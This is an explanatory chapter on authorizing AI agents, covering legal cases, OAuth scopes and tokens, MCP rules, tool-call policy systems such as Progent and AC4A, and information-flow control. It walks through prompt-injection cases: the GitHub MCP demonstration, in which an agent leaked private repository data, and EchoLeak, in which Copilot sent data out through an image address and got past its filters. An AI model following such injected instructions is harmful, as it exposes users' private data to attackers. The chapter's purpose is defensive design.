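
### What the employer and the person in the record can refuse

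Mara's employer may have given her its permissions because she is trained, is bound by a contract or can be disciplined for misusing them. It need not give the same permissions to a program to which none of this applies. The person the data concerns may also have a say. Surapani and colleagues place data subjects alongside users at the top of their hierarchy of principals, because a person's data or consent can constrain a task that someone else started. Acme's contact therefore counts as a principal but isn't present to refuse anything, so the employer has to build the contact's legal rights into its own policy, including any legal limits on the purposes for which the data may be used.

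US health-privacy law explicitly distinguishes reading a record from sending it elsewhere. The Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) defines "use" as handling health information inside the organisation that holds it, and "disclosure" as releasing it, or giving access to it, outside that organisation. Suppose a physician employed by a hospital wants an outside company's AI to summarise a patient's record for the hospital. Reading the record is a use, but sending it to the company is a disclosure, so the physician's right to read it doesn't determine whether the company may receive it.

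The rule calls such a company a "business associate". The hospital may send it patient information only after obtaining assurance, normally in a written contract, that the company will safeguard the information. The contract must state what the company may do with the data and, with narrow exceptions, can't permit anything the hospital itself is forbidden to do. Any subcontractor that handles the data must accept the same restrictions. A physician usually has no authority to sign such a contract for the hospital. Pasting the record into a chatbot that the hospital has no agreement with could therefore break the rule, even if the summary is accurate and only the physician sees it.

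The recipient also affects how much the hospital may send. The Privacy Rule generally limits disclosures to the minimum necessary but exempts disclosures to another healthcare provider for treatment. The hospital could therefore send the full record to a specialist treating the patient, but it would have to consider which parts the AI company needs.

The answer would be different if the hospital ran the model on its own servers and the vendor never had access to patient information, because supplying the software would not by itself make the vendor a business associate. It would also be different if the patient shared the record. The Privacy Rule binds healthcare organisations and their contractors, not patients, so a patient who obtains a copy may give it to almost any app, including one run by the AI company that could not lawfully receive it from the physician.

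### When a platform refuses the user's agent

Mara's employer owns the customer database, so the employer decides whether the assistant may access it. Many agents instead work in accounts that people hold with other companies. A user may be happy to delegate access to an agent, but the company that runs the website may object. US courts have considered two such disputes.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users' consent wasn't enough to authorize Power Ventures to keep accessing Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Power Ventures ran a website that brought a person's social networks together. In December 2008 it offered a prize for recruiting friends, and users who took part let it send invitations through their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent it a letter ordering it to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power Ventures switched addresses and carried on.

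Facebook sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the users' consent may have been enough at first, but not after Facebook had expressly refused access. It compared Power Ventures to someone who has a friend's key to a safe deposit box but arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. The friend's permission doesn't oblige the bank to let that person in. The court also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the act, so Facebook's letter and block were important to the case.

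Amazon hoped for the same result against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. When Amazon sued in November 2025, Perplexity accused it of opposing customers' right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf", Customer Experience Dive reported. Amazon also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) notes that Amazon was developing its own shopping agents.

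In March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge found that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access and that permission from Amazon's customers didn't change this. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the decision as extending *Power Ventures* to AI agents. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal, then cancelled it on August 4.

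The appeal turned on how the assistant reaches Amazon:

1. The user tells the assistant what to find or buy.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser on the user's computer carries them out and communicates with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, and the court concluded that the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. Power Ventures, by contrast, had caused messages to be sent on Facebook from its own systems. The opinion calls the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary agent users to criminal liability. Amazon's claim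 under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason as the federal one, even though the state law may define access more broadly (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

The court did not establish a right to delegate. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court asked who accessed Amazon's computers and did not focus on whether Perplexity had authorisation. The court left open claims based on contract or other civil wrongs, and a footnote preserved Amazon's ability to regulate its users' access through its terms of service. The court was also judging Amazon's likelihood of success on an early record, not giving a final verdict. Cooley warns that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers contact the website directly, could still lead to liability under the hacking laws.

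The ruling works against the separate identity that security engineers want agents to have. Perplexity won partly because its assistant worked through the user's browser, and Amazon had complained that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers and contacts websites directly may be easier to identify and to sue. The ruling doesn't penalise an agent for identifying itself, but a website that can recognise an agent can send the kind of refusal that led to Power Ventures' defeat.

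Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are entitled and best placed to guard against the actions of AI agents (MLex, 2026). The Ninth Circuit refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice telling shoppers that an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

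The dispute in late 2026 is therefore close to Mara's second question. Amazon's customers may shop in their own accounts, but Amazon argues that they have agreed not to let an unapproved agent do it for them. If a court accepts that argument, some of the legal risk could pass to the customers. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now sue the users themselves. He sees a case for enforcing a website owner's clearly stated wishes, but worries that people could face serious liability just for not checking the terms of every site they visit.

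### The objection that Mara could copy the record by hand

If Mara can read the margin notes, she can retype them, photograph them or read them aloud over the phone. Forbidding her to delegate their export might therefore seem only to make her copy them herself.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro make a more general version of this objection in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), which defends capabilities, Hardy's preferred remedy for the confused deputy. Critics complained that a holder could pass a capability to someone else, while a system with a central list of permitted users could forbid this. They reply that the list doesn't prevent sharing either. If Alice may read a file and can communicate with Bob, she can read it whenever he asks and send him the contents. Bob gets the same information without being on the list, so forbidding Alice to pass on her permission changes only how he gets it.

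The argument is sound, and designers of access controls have conceded much of it. Griffiths and Wade left the same gap open in System R, and Microsoft's documentation acknowledges that a reader without the right to copy can photograph the screen or retype the text. Mara could paste the margin notes into the conversation in a few seconds, defeating the rule that keeps them from her assistant.

But Mara's ability to copy a record by hand doesn't give her permission to export it. If that ability made a ban on delegated export pointless, it would make the ban on her own exports pointless too. Employers keep such bans because most employees obey them, and because a clear rule lets employers discipline those who don't. An agent also changes the risk in ways that the relay argument leaves out.

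Scale and speed are the most obvious differences. Suppose the database holds 5,000 customer records and copying one by hand takes ten minutes. Mara would need about 833 hours, or 21 working weeks, to copy them all, and someone would probably notice. An agent that copies ten records a second would finish in under nine minutes. This difference is a good reason to withhold bulk export, but a weaker reason to forbid an agent to copy one record, since a cap on the number of records would remove most of it.

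Delegating export also makes it harder to establish who is accountable. Mara knows what she has copied when she chooses to retype the notes, but if an assistant exports them, the cause might be her request, the model's misreading of it, the employer's configuration or a vendor's bug. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace an agent's important actions to a human, confirm that they stayed within what that human delegated, and contest them afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three. Better logs would reduce this problem, so it is partly a reason to delay delegating export.

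An employer may also have given Mara a permission because it trusts her judgement. She might know that a complaint in one of the letters was a joke, or that a certain figure would offend Acme's new finance director. Copying by hand makes her look at each passage before she shares it. How much this matters depends on the task and on how good the model is. It matters little when the assistant is filling in a standard form, and Mara may copy carelessly when she's tired. The employer could also preserve her judgement by letting the assistant prepare the export and requiring her to approve it.

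Exposure to hostile text is the most serious difference, because it can cause a leak even if Mara doesn't want to break a rule. The relay argument assumes that Alice chooses to help Bob, but a prompt injection may come from someone Mara never agreed to help. If she found an instruction to AI readers in an old letter, she would probably ignore it. An assistant with permission to export might comply, and the same text could work on every assistant that reads a copy. People fall for fraudulent e-mails too, but giving the agent permission to export adds a second reader whom an attacker can try to fool.

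Restricting Mara's assistant does not prevent Mara from leaking the notes herself. If her employer fears that she will do so deliberately, it has to stop her from reading them or control the channels through which data can leave. The relay argument also counts against banning delegation altogether. If Mara has no approved way to let an assistant read the contract and letters, she may paste the whole record, including the margin notes, into a chatbot her employer doesn't know about, and the database log will show only that she opened the page.

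## Limits on resources and operations

For Mara's assistant to read Acme's contract and letters but not the margin notes, her grant has to name those parts of the record. The tokens shown so far can't limit access this way because they carry only the scope "customer.read".

### What a scope leaves out

A scope such as "files.read" combines a kind of data with an operation. It can't specify a particular file, so an agent that needs one contract gets access to every file. It also can't limit how often the agent reads files or restrict the arguments of a request, for example to confine a search to one folder or one month.

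*Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher whose agent downloads hundreds of papers through his subscription to an academic database. The database flags this as a possible attack and locks the account, so the researcher loses access too. He might have been happy to allow 100 papers an hour, but he can only grant or withhold a scope.

An organisation could define narrower scopes, such as "acme.contract.read". But if Mara's company has 5,000 customer records, each with a contract, letters and margin notes, it would need 30,000 scopes to control reading and writing separately for each part. Chen and colleagues call this "scope explosion" and consider such a list unmanageable on a consent screen.

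### A structured request for one record

RFC 9396, a May 2023 standard, offers an alternative. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, start from permissions that a scope expresses badly, such as transferring 45 euros to a particular merchant. Their standard lets a program send a structured description of the access it wants, called "authorization_details". For Mara's brief, it could be:

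```json
[
  {
    "type": "customer_record",
    "locations": ["https://crm.example.com/"],
    "identifier": "acme",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "datatypes": ["contract", "letters"]
  }
]
```

This request is for read access to two parts of one record in one database. The "type" field determines which other fields may appear and what they mean. The standard doesn't define a type for customer records, so the company's developers would have to. The assistant also doesn't need to know Acme's identifier in advance. In a similar example in the standard, a program requests a medical record without knowing its number, and the user picks the record while approving the request.

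Every action listed in an object applies to every datatype listed in it. If Mara also wanted the assistant to save its brief in a "drafts" part of the record, a developer might add "write" to the actions and "drafts" to the datatypes. The assistant could then use either action on any of the three parts, so it could rewrite the contract. To avoid this, the developer has to put the permission to write drafts in a second object.

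A field limits the assistant only if the authorization server and the database both apply it. The authorization server must refuse a request that contains a type or field it doesn't recognise. If the assistant sent a "max_reads" field to a server that had no such field, the request would fail, which is safer than issuing a token without the limit. The server must also make the approved details available to the database, whose code must apply them. If that code checked "identifier" and "actions" but skipped "datatypes", the database would return the margin notes even though Mara had approved a narrow request.

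A leftover scope could have the same effect. One request may contain both a scope and structured details, and the standard lets the designers of each API (the interface through which programs use a service) decide how the two combine. If Mara's token had both the details above and the scope "customer.read", the database might accept either as sufficient. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that each API use only one.

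Developers also need to know which types a service supports and how to fill them in. The standard doesn't define a way to publish this information, so developers rely on private agreements. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), which is still a draft, proposes a way for programs to look it up automatically.

### From visible tools to quantities

A company can limit an agent at several levels, and each leaves something open that the next one closes:

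| Level | Rule for Mara's brief | What the assistant could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Show only the customer database's tools | Export records |
| Calls | Allow reading, refuse export | Read any customer's record |
| Arguments | The customer must be Acme | Read the margin notes |
| Returned fields | Return only the contract and letters | Read them thousands of times |
| Quantity | Allow at most 20 reads | Read them 20 times |

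Hiding a tool is the weakest of these limits unless something else enforces the restriction. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* distinguishes the tools an agent can call from the actions it has authority to take. GitHub's MCP server, which gives agents access to the code-hosting site, filters the list of tools to match the permissions of the user's token (GitHub, 2026). If a developer hid a tool but left the token with broad permissions, an agent that can run its own code might send the same request directly to the service.

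Limiting a call's arguments can't always replace limiting the fields it returns. If the only available call returns the whole record, no argument will exclude the margin notes, so the database has to remove them from its response. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit on returned fields for an analytics service, which may read customers' names and identifiers but not their e-mail addresses.

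Quantity limits are harder to enforce because a service can't check them from one request. The database has to count the assistant's reads, and it should attach the count to Mara's grant rather than to the token, so that the assistant can't reset the count by renewing the token. A structured request can specify a payment of 123.50 euros, but the payment service still has to make sure that the agent doesn't make the payment twice. Agents that share a budget would also need a shared count.

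Surapani and colleagues name limits on what an agent accumulates as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. Suppose the company lets Mara's assistant read any one contract for a price comparison. After 40 reads, the assistant has most of the company's price list, although no single read broke a rule. Some research systems set budgets. For example, ToolFence, which the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* covers, checks whether an agent's calls stay within an assigned budget.

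### Why reading, searching, downloading and sharing need separate permissions

It is tempting to treat all four as kinds of reading. But they expose different things, even when one interface offers them together.

Reading returns the contents of a record the assistant names, while searching shows which records match a condition it gives. A search can therefore reveal data the assistant isn't allowed to open. Suppose the database hides notes on profit margins but still lets the assistant search by profit margin. The assistant could check whether Acme's margin is above 50 percent, then above 25 or 75, and so on. Seven such searches would be enough to find any whole-number margin from 0 to 100 percent. A permission to search therefore has to name the fields the assistant may search as well as those it may see.

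Downloading everything may look like a single read in a log, but it requires permission for every record. Sharing gives someone else access, even if it returns no data to the assistant, and that access may last long after the brief is finished.

Interfaces often combine operations for convenience. In October, GitHub (2025) merged several tools on its MCP server. One tool, "issue_write", now creates and updates issues, which are bug reports or requests. Another adds, removes and reorders sub-issues. Each tool's "method" argument selects the operation. A rule that allowed the second tool by name alone would therefore let an agent remove sub-issues when it should only add them. To prevent this, the rule also has to restrict the "method" argument.

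### Progent's rules on tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks every tool call against rules on the tool's name and arguments. In simplified form, a rule for Mara's brief might be:

```
allow read_record
when customer == "acme" and section in ["contract", "letters"]
```

Progent works in four steps:

1. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and the list of tools. It hasn't yet read any outside material, so an injected instruction can't influence these rules.
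2. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code compares it with the rules. Rules that forbid a call take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, the agent then gets an error message and can try something else.
3. After a call, the language model may propose new rules that take the result into account.
4. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, tests whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't. If not, they take effect at once. Otherwise they need approval.

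If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A malicious e-mail might cause the language model to propose permission to write to an attacker's address, but the solver would still classify that as an expansion.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack messages, travel and office work, and ASB has ten other scenarios. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the rules in all the tests below.

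| Test | Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

These large reductions come from the sensible rules the language model wrote, not from the approval step. To simulate a careless user, the researchers had the system approve every expansion automatically, so the solver's verdict blocked nothing. The model's first set of rules, without any updates, already cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

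The AgentDojo result is also better evidence for limits on actions than for limits on reading. The researchers allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task, so the test mostly measured whether Progent blocked harmful actions such as payments to an attacker. They excluded two attacks that steer an agent towards a different hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop manipulation within permitted choices. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. The researchers' handwritten rules stopped these attacks too.

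Progent checks only tool calls. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that this leaves attacks on an agent's written output unaddressed, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand. An injected instruction could make Mara's assistant put a false price in the brief without making a forbidden call. The rules also apply to one call at a time, so they can limit how many e-mails each call fetches but not the total for a task.

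### AC4A's permissions on resources

If three of the database's tools can return a letter, Progent needs a suitable rule for each. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, attach the permission to the letter itself. A service's developers arrange its data as a tree and define the actions that apply to it. For each call, they also supply a function that works out which permissions the call needs. Suppose Mara has granted access to two parts of Acme's record and the assistant asks for the whole record:

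```
Granted:  Customer(Acme)::Section(contract), read
          Customer(Acme)::Section(letters), read
Needed:   Customer(Acme)::Section(?), read
Missing:  Customer(Acme)::Section(margin-notes), read
```

The question mark stands for every section. AC4A subtracts the permissions Mara granted from those the call needs, and allows the call only if none remain. This call needs access to the margin notes, which Mara didn't grant, so AC4A refuses it. The assistant can then ask for the contract and letters separately.

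AC4A can apply the same permissions when an agent uses a web browser. A configuration file links parts of a web page to permissions. Before the agent receives the page, AC4A hides the parts it isn't permitted to see.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A with agents running on GPT-5.4-mini. In a tic-tac-toe game, an agent could view past games only after the user granted read access, and delete them only after a separate grant. In a flight-booking task, permission to read a calendar for June 2026 didn't let the agent read July or add an event on June 29. Permission to view flights didn't let it book one, and permission to book one didn't let it read the user's credit card. These demonstrations show that the mechanism works on real applications. However, the researchers triggered the forbidden requests themselves and didn't measure how often attacks succeed or how much legitimate work AC4A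 blocks, so the results can't be compared with Progent's.

AC4A's main weakness is that it relies on developers to translate calls into permissions correctly. If a developer's translation function lists only January's calendar for a call that reads until mid-February, AC4A will allow the call to read the extra weeks. The paper's sample calendar function treats a call as reading unless its name contains a word such as "create" or "update", so a call named "share_events" would need only permission to read. In the browser, parts of a page that the configuration file doesn't mention stay visible, whereas Progent blocks whatever its rules omit.

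AC4A's permissions also can't yet compare numbers, so to allow purchases under $200, a developer would have to define "checkout under 200 USD" as a separate resource. Permissions last until someone removes them. If a user lets an agent change one event on a certain day, the agent can later delete another event on that day.

### The GitHub MCP demonstration of 2025

On GitHub, programmers keep their code in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can post an issue on a public one. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how its researchers used such an issue to get private data out of an agent:

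1. They set up an account with a public repository containing a Pacman game and several private repositories.
2. They posted an issue on the public repository with hidden instructions for any agent that read it.
3. The account's owner asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus, then a new model, to look at the open issues.
4. The agent followed the instructions and read the private repositories.
5. It then put what it had found into a pull request, or proposed change, on the public repository, where anyone could read it.

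The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary. These details belonged to a demonstration account, and the write-up describes no theft from a real user. Invariant Labs says the server's code had no flaw. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent had access to the private information because it worked on the user's account. The program running the agent asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow".

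GitHub's older tokens could reach every repository their owner could, and the "repo" scope gave broad access to all data in private ones. Since October 2022, GitHub had also offered fine-grained tokens, which let the owner choose both the repositories and the permissions (GitHub, 2022). A token limited to the Pacman repository would have prevented this leak, because GitHub would have refused to return the private data.

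The agent would still have obeyed a stranger. With permission to write to the Pacman repository, it could have closed other people's issues or proposed malicious code. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the programmer Simon Willison attributes the leak to a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Limiting the grant to a single public repository removes the private data, but a grant for a single private repository might leave all three conditions in place if outsiders' text ends up there too, for example when staff paste in customers' complaints. Mara's grant has this problem because Acme's letters and the margin notes are in the same record, so she needs a limit on fields as well as on records.

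Invariant Labs argues that token permissions are often too rigid, and recommends a rule that stops an agent from using more than one repository per session. The company sells the product that enforces this rule, but its complaint has some basis. GitHub sets a limit of 50 fine-grained tokens (*Managing your personal access tokens*), so a programmer who made a new one for every task would have to keep deleting old ones. The session rule needs no new tokens, but it would also block a legitimate request to read a bug report in one repository and fix the code in another.

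GitHub (2025) announced a different remedy, lockdown mode, in December. It hides from the agent any content in public repositories written by people who don't have permission to change the code. This would have kept the malicious issue from the agent, but an agent in lockdown mode can't help a programmer sort through bug reports from the public.

### When a task needs something the grant left out

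Narrow rules can block work that nobody foresaw. Suppose Acme mentions in a letter that it is withholding payment over a disputed invoice. A good brief should explain the dispute, but Mara's grant doesn't include invoices. If this happens often, she may give up on narrow grants and approve everything.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent caused at most a marginal drop in the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed. They compared its rules with a coarser defence that chooses which tools to allow before the task begins and ignores the arguments passed to them. In this test, agents completed fewer legitimate tasks with the coarser defence, and more attacks succeeded, because it had to either block a tool completely or allow every use of it.

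Only 6% of Progent's updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval, but the share of tasks interrupted for approval could be higher. If each task involved ten updates, each with an independent 6% chance of needing approval, about 46% of tasks would interrupt the user at least once. Many of the benchmark's tasks have clearly defined goals, so open-ended work would probably require more approvals.

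A company can avoid some interruptions by allowing harmless exploration from the start. For example, Mara's assistant could be allowed to list the sections of Acme's record without opening them. It would then know that there is an invoice section and could request access to only that section.

A request for more access should be as narrow as the original grant. When AC4A refuses a call, it shows the user which permission is missing, so Mara could add access to Acme's invoices and nothing else. Zehavi proposes a standard error message for the same purpose in OAuth. According to GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide*, GitHub's MCP server already asks for more access when a tool needs a scope that the user hasn't granted. However, it can't request only part of a scope.

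AC4A lets the user choose what happens after a refusal. The agent can ask for the permission, look for another way, or have a language model draft the permission for the user to confirm. In a fourth mode, called YOLO, the system grants any permission the language model decides is missing. Sharma and Grossman say this mode provides no security beyond keeping a log. Li and colleagues suggest a compromise for OAuth, in which the agent holds a broader token and creates narrower ones from it. If a service refuses a request, the agent can create a token with the extra permission without involving the user. This avoids interrupting the user, but an injected instruction could then obtain any permission the broader token covers.

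An attacker can also try to exploit requests for approval, since the same e-mail that reveals a legitimate need may contain a malicious instruction. In Progent's tests, human review of the rules stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but the researchers assumed that the reviewer would notice a malicious address and refuse unrestricted payments. Even when the user approved everything, only 1.0% of attacks succeeded. Attacks that told the language model to loosen its rules raised that figure only slightly.

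## Limits on audience, for credentials and for data

The narrow grants described so far limit what Mara's assistant can read, but not where the data goes afterwards. The audience limit covers this, although the term refers to two separate limits. A token's audience is the service that should accept it, while the audience for data is everyone who may receive it, including people, programs and public places such as websites.

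Limiting where a credential works doesn't limit where the data obtained with it can go. If the assistant's token works only at the customer database, a thief can't use it to read Mara's mail. But once the database has returned the Acme record, the assistant can send the record through any channel it has, without using the token.

### Tying a token to one service

A scope such as "email" or "channels:read" names a type of access without naming the service where the program will use it. RFC 8707, a February 2020 standard, fills this gap. Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, define a "resource" parameter that tells the authorization server where a program intends to use its token. For Mara's brief, the exchange would run as follows:

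1. The assistant asks for permission to read customer records and gives the database's address, "https://crm.example.com/", as the resource.
2. The authorization server can show Mara this address when it asks for her approval. If it doesn't accept the address, it returns the error "invalid_target".
3. After Mara approves, the assistant names the database again when it requests the token.
4. The authorization server issues a token with the database's address in its "aud" (audience) field.
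5. The database compares this field with its own address and refuses the token if they don't match.

The token might then contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "mara",
  "act": { "sub": "renewal-assistant" },
  "scope": "customer.read",
  "aud": "https://crm.example.com/"
}
```

A program may name several services in one request, but it then asks for every scope at every service. Suppose the assistant needs to read customer records and write e-mails, so it requests "read" and "write" for both the database and the mail service. Its token could also let it change customer records and read Mara's mail. Either service could also reuse the token at the other. Campbell and colleagues therefore encourage developers to request one service per token. Mara can still approve both services at once, and the assistant can then request a token for each.

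If a vendor hosts customer databases for many companies on one server, the address should also be specific enough to identify Mara's company. Otherwise, another company on that server might be able to use her token to reach her employer's records.

The fourth step is the least certain because the standard recommends, but doesn't require, that the authorization server restrict the token. A server that ignores the parameter could issue a token that other services also accept, and the assistant might not notice. According to the IETF draft *Resource Token Response Parameter* (December 2025), programs have no practical, standard way to confirm that a token is valid for the service they intended. The draft proposes that the authorization server name the service in its response.

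### Why an MCP server must not forward tokens

The audience check is especially important when an MCP server sits between the assistant and the database. Under the July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), an agent must name the MCP server in the resource parameter, even if the authorization server doesn't support that parameter. The MCP server must check that each token was meant for it and must not "accept or transit any other tokens". To reach the database, it needs a second token from the database's authorization server. The requirement to name the server was already in the June 2025 rules (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

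The assistant could save a step by getting a token for the database and handing it to the MCP server, which would forward it unchecked. Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes several problems with this. Someone with a stolen database token could use the MCP server to take data out. The MCP server couldn't reliably tell which program was calling, and the database's log might attribute the requests to the wrong one. If the MCP server limited the number of requests, a program could avoid the limit by using the same token directly with the database. If several services accepted the token, an attacker who broke into one could use the token at the others.

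These rules apply only when an MCP server uses authorization, which the protocol makes optional. They also don't control what the server does with data. Even with two correctly issued tokens, the Acme record passes through the MCP server on its way to the assistant, and the server's operator could keep a copy.

### How reading and sending add up to export

Suppose Mara's employer now lets the assistant read the margin notes, so that it can write fuller briefs, and send e-mail, so that sales staff have fewer chores. Neither permission explicitly allows export, but together they let the assistant paste the notes into a message to Acme, which exports them. Mara has no right to disclose the notes, so she couldn't have granted this permission directly.

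Someone who reviews permissions one at a time will miss the routes out that are created when an assistant can both read data and send it. An assistant with 20 sources of data and five ways to send it has 100 possible routes out. Adding a sixth way to send data opens 20 more, even if nobody changes what the assistant may read.

A system can also drop correctly written restrictions when it converts a policy into a credential. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The written policy records both the content and the recipient, but the system converts it into a general credential for sending mail. The mail service can check this credential correctly and still deliver any message to anyone, because the credential includes neither restriction. Either the mail service has to receive the restrictions, or another component has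 to apply them before the message reaches the service.

The simplest restriction is a list of allowed recipients. If the assistant may write only to Mara, her account team and Acme's contact, an injected instruction can't make it e-mail a stranger. But the list would still let the margin notes go to Acme's contact. The rule therefore has to tie each class of data to its own recipients:

| Data | Permitted recipients |
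|---|---|
| Contract and letters | Mara, her account team, Acme's contact |
| Margin notes | Mara, her account team |

Who has access through each name on such a list also needs checking at the time of sending. A chat channel called "Acme account team" might have gained a contractor since the employer wrote the rule, and a shared folder might be open to the public. A sample policy in Microsoft's *Information-flow control* looks up a Teams channel's current members before the agent posts there.

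Some companies instead scan outgoing messages for confidential material. A scanner that looks for "32%" will miss "just under a third". *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) notes that pattern filters miss information an agent has derived from protected records, and proposes having a language model compare the records with the outgoing text. Ordinary code runs this check whenever the agent calls a tool that writes or shares data, so an attacker can't make the agent skip it. The comparison still depends on the model's judgement.

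### Hosted models, logs and web addresses as recipients

Sending an e-mail is an obvious disclosure, but an assistant can also disclose data while doing things that look like reading, calculating or displaying an answer:

| Action | Who may receive the data |
|---|---|
| Summarising a letter with a hosted model | The company that runs the model |
| Recording a request in a log | Everyone who can read the log |
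| Searching the web for a phrase from the record | The search company |
| Posting a comment on a public code repository | Everyone |
| Displaying an image from another website | The operator of that website |

A rule that covers only messages would miss most of these. A search can reveal information through its query, even if it returns nothing confidential. If the assistant looks up "Acme insolvency", the search company learns that someone at Mara's firm is worried about Acme.

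Microsoft 365 Copilot had a gap of this kind in 2025 that let an outsider extract a company's data by sending an employee one e-mail containing instructions for Copilot (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could follow the instructions and put private data into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then contacted that address automatically, which delivered the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

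Copilot was allowed to read the employee's e-mails and files, so a check on reading rights would have found nothing wrong. *EchoLeak* explains that Copilot already had a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a browser rule that blocked unapproved websites. The attack got past all three, which were designed to detect suspicious text and addresses. A check on outgoing data could have refused the request, however it was disguised, because the address contained private information.

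Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, attributes the vulnerability to the same three conditions as the GitHub leak: private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out. He had seen related attacks in about a dozen products. Researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by June 11. An assessment made three days later, in GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), lists no exploitation.

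### Following labels from a source to an outgoing call

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares access control to a gate, since it allows or denies an agent's request for a resource. Information-flow control still applies after the agent has received the data. It labels each piece of data, carries the label over to anything the agent makes from that data, and checks the label before the agent acts.

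One useful label is the set of people who may read the data. If the assistant produces z from x and y, then

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

and it may send z to a set of recipients R only if

R ⊆ readers(z)

In an example from Microsoft that involves no attacker, Alex asks an agent to answer his e-mails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see them yet, has written to ask about them. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's e-mail, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Only Alex may therefore read text based on both, so the agent can't send Marco a reply on its own. It could do so if Priya had copied Marco on her e-mail.

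A second label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything based partly on untrusted data becomes untrusted. A policy can then prevent untrusted text from causing the assistant to send an e-mail or make a payment. The practical problem is that the assistant's whole conversation becomes untrusted as soon as the assistant reads a letter from Acme.

CaMeL and Fides, both from 2025, reduce this problem by keeping the data away from the model that plans the work. In CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, one language model turns the user's request into a program without seeing any untrusted data. A second model reads the data and returns values, but it can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy at every tool call.

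Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe Fides, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model choose one step at a time. If Mara asked it to summarise Acme's letters and send the summary to her manager, it could work as follows:

1. The planning model requests the letters. Fides stores them in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
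2. The planning model has a separate model summarise the variable. This second model has no tools, and Fides stores its summary in another variable.
3. The planning model calls the e-mail tool with the manager's address and the name of the second variable.
4. Ordinary code checks that the decision to send came from trusted material and, depending on the policy, that the manager may read the summary. It then inserts the text and sends the e-mail.

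An instruction hidden in a letter could still ruin the summary, for example by making it empty. But it couldn't change the address, because the planning model never receives the letter.

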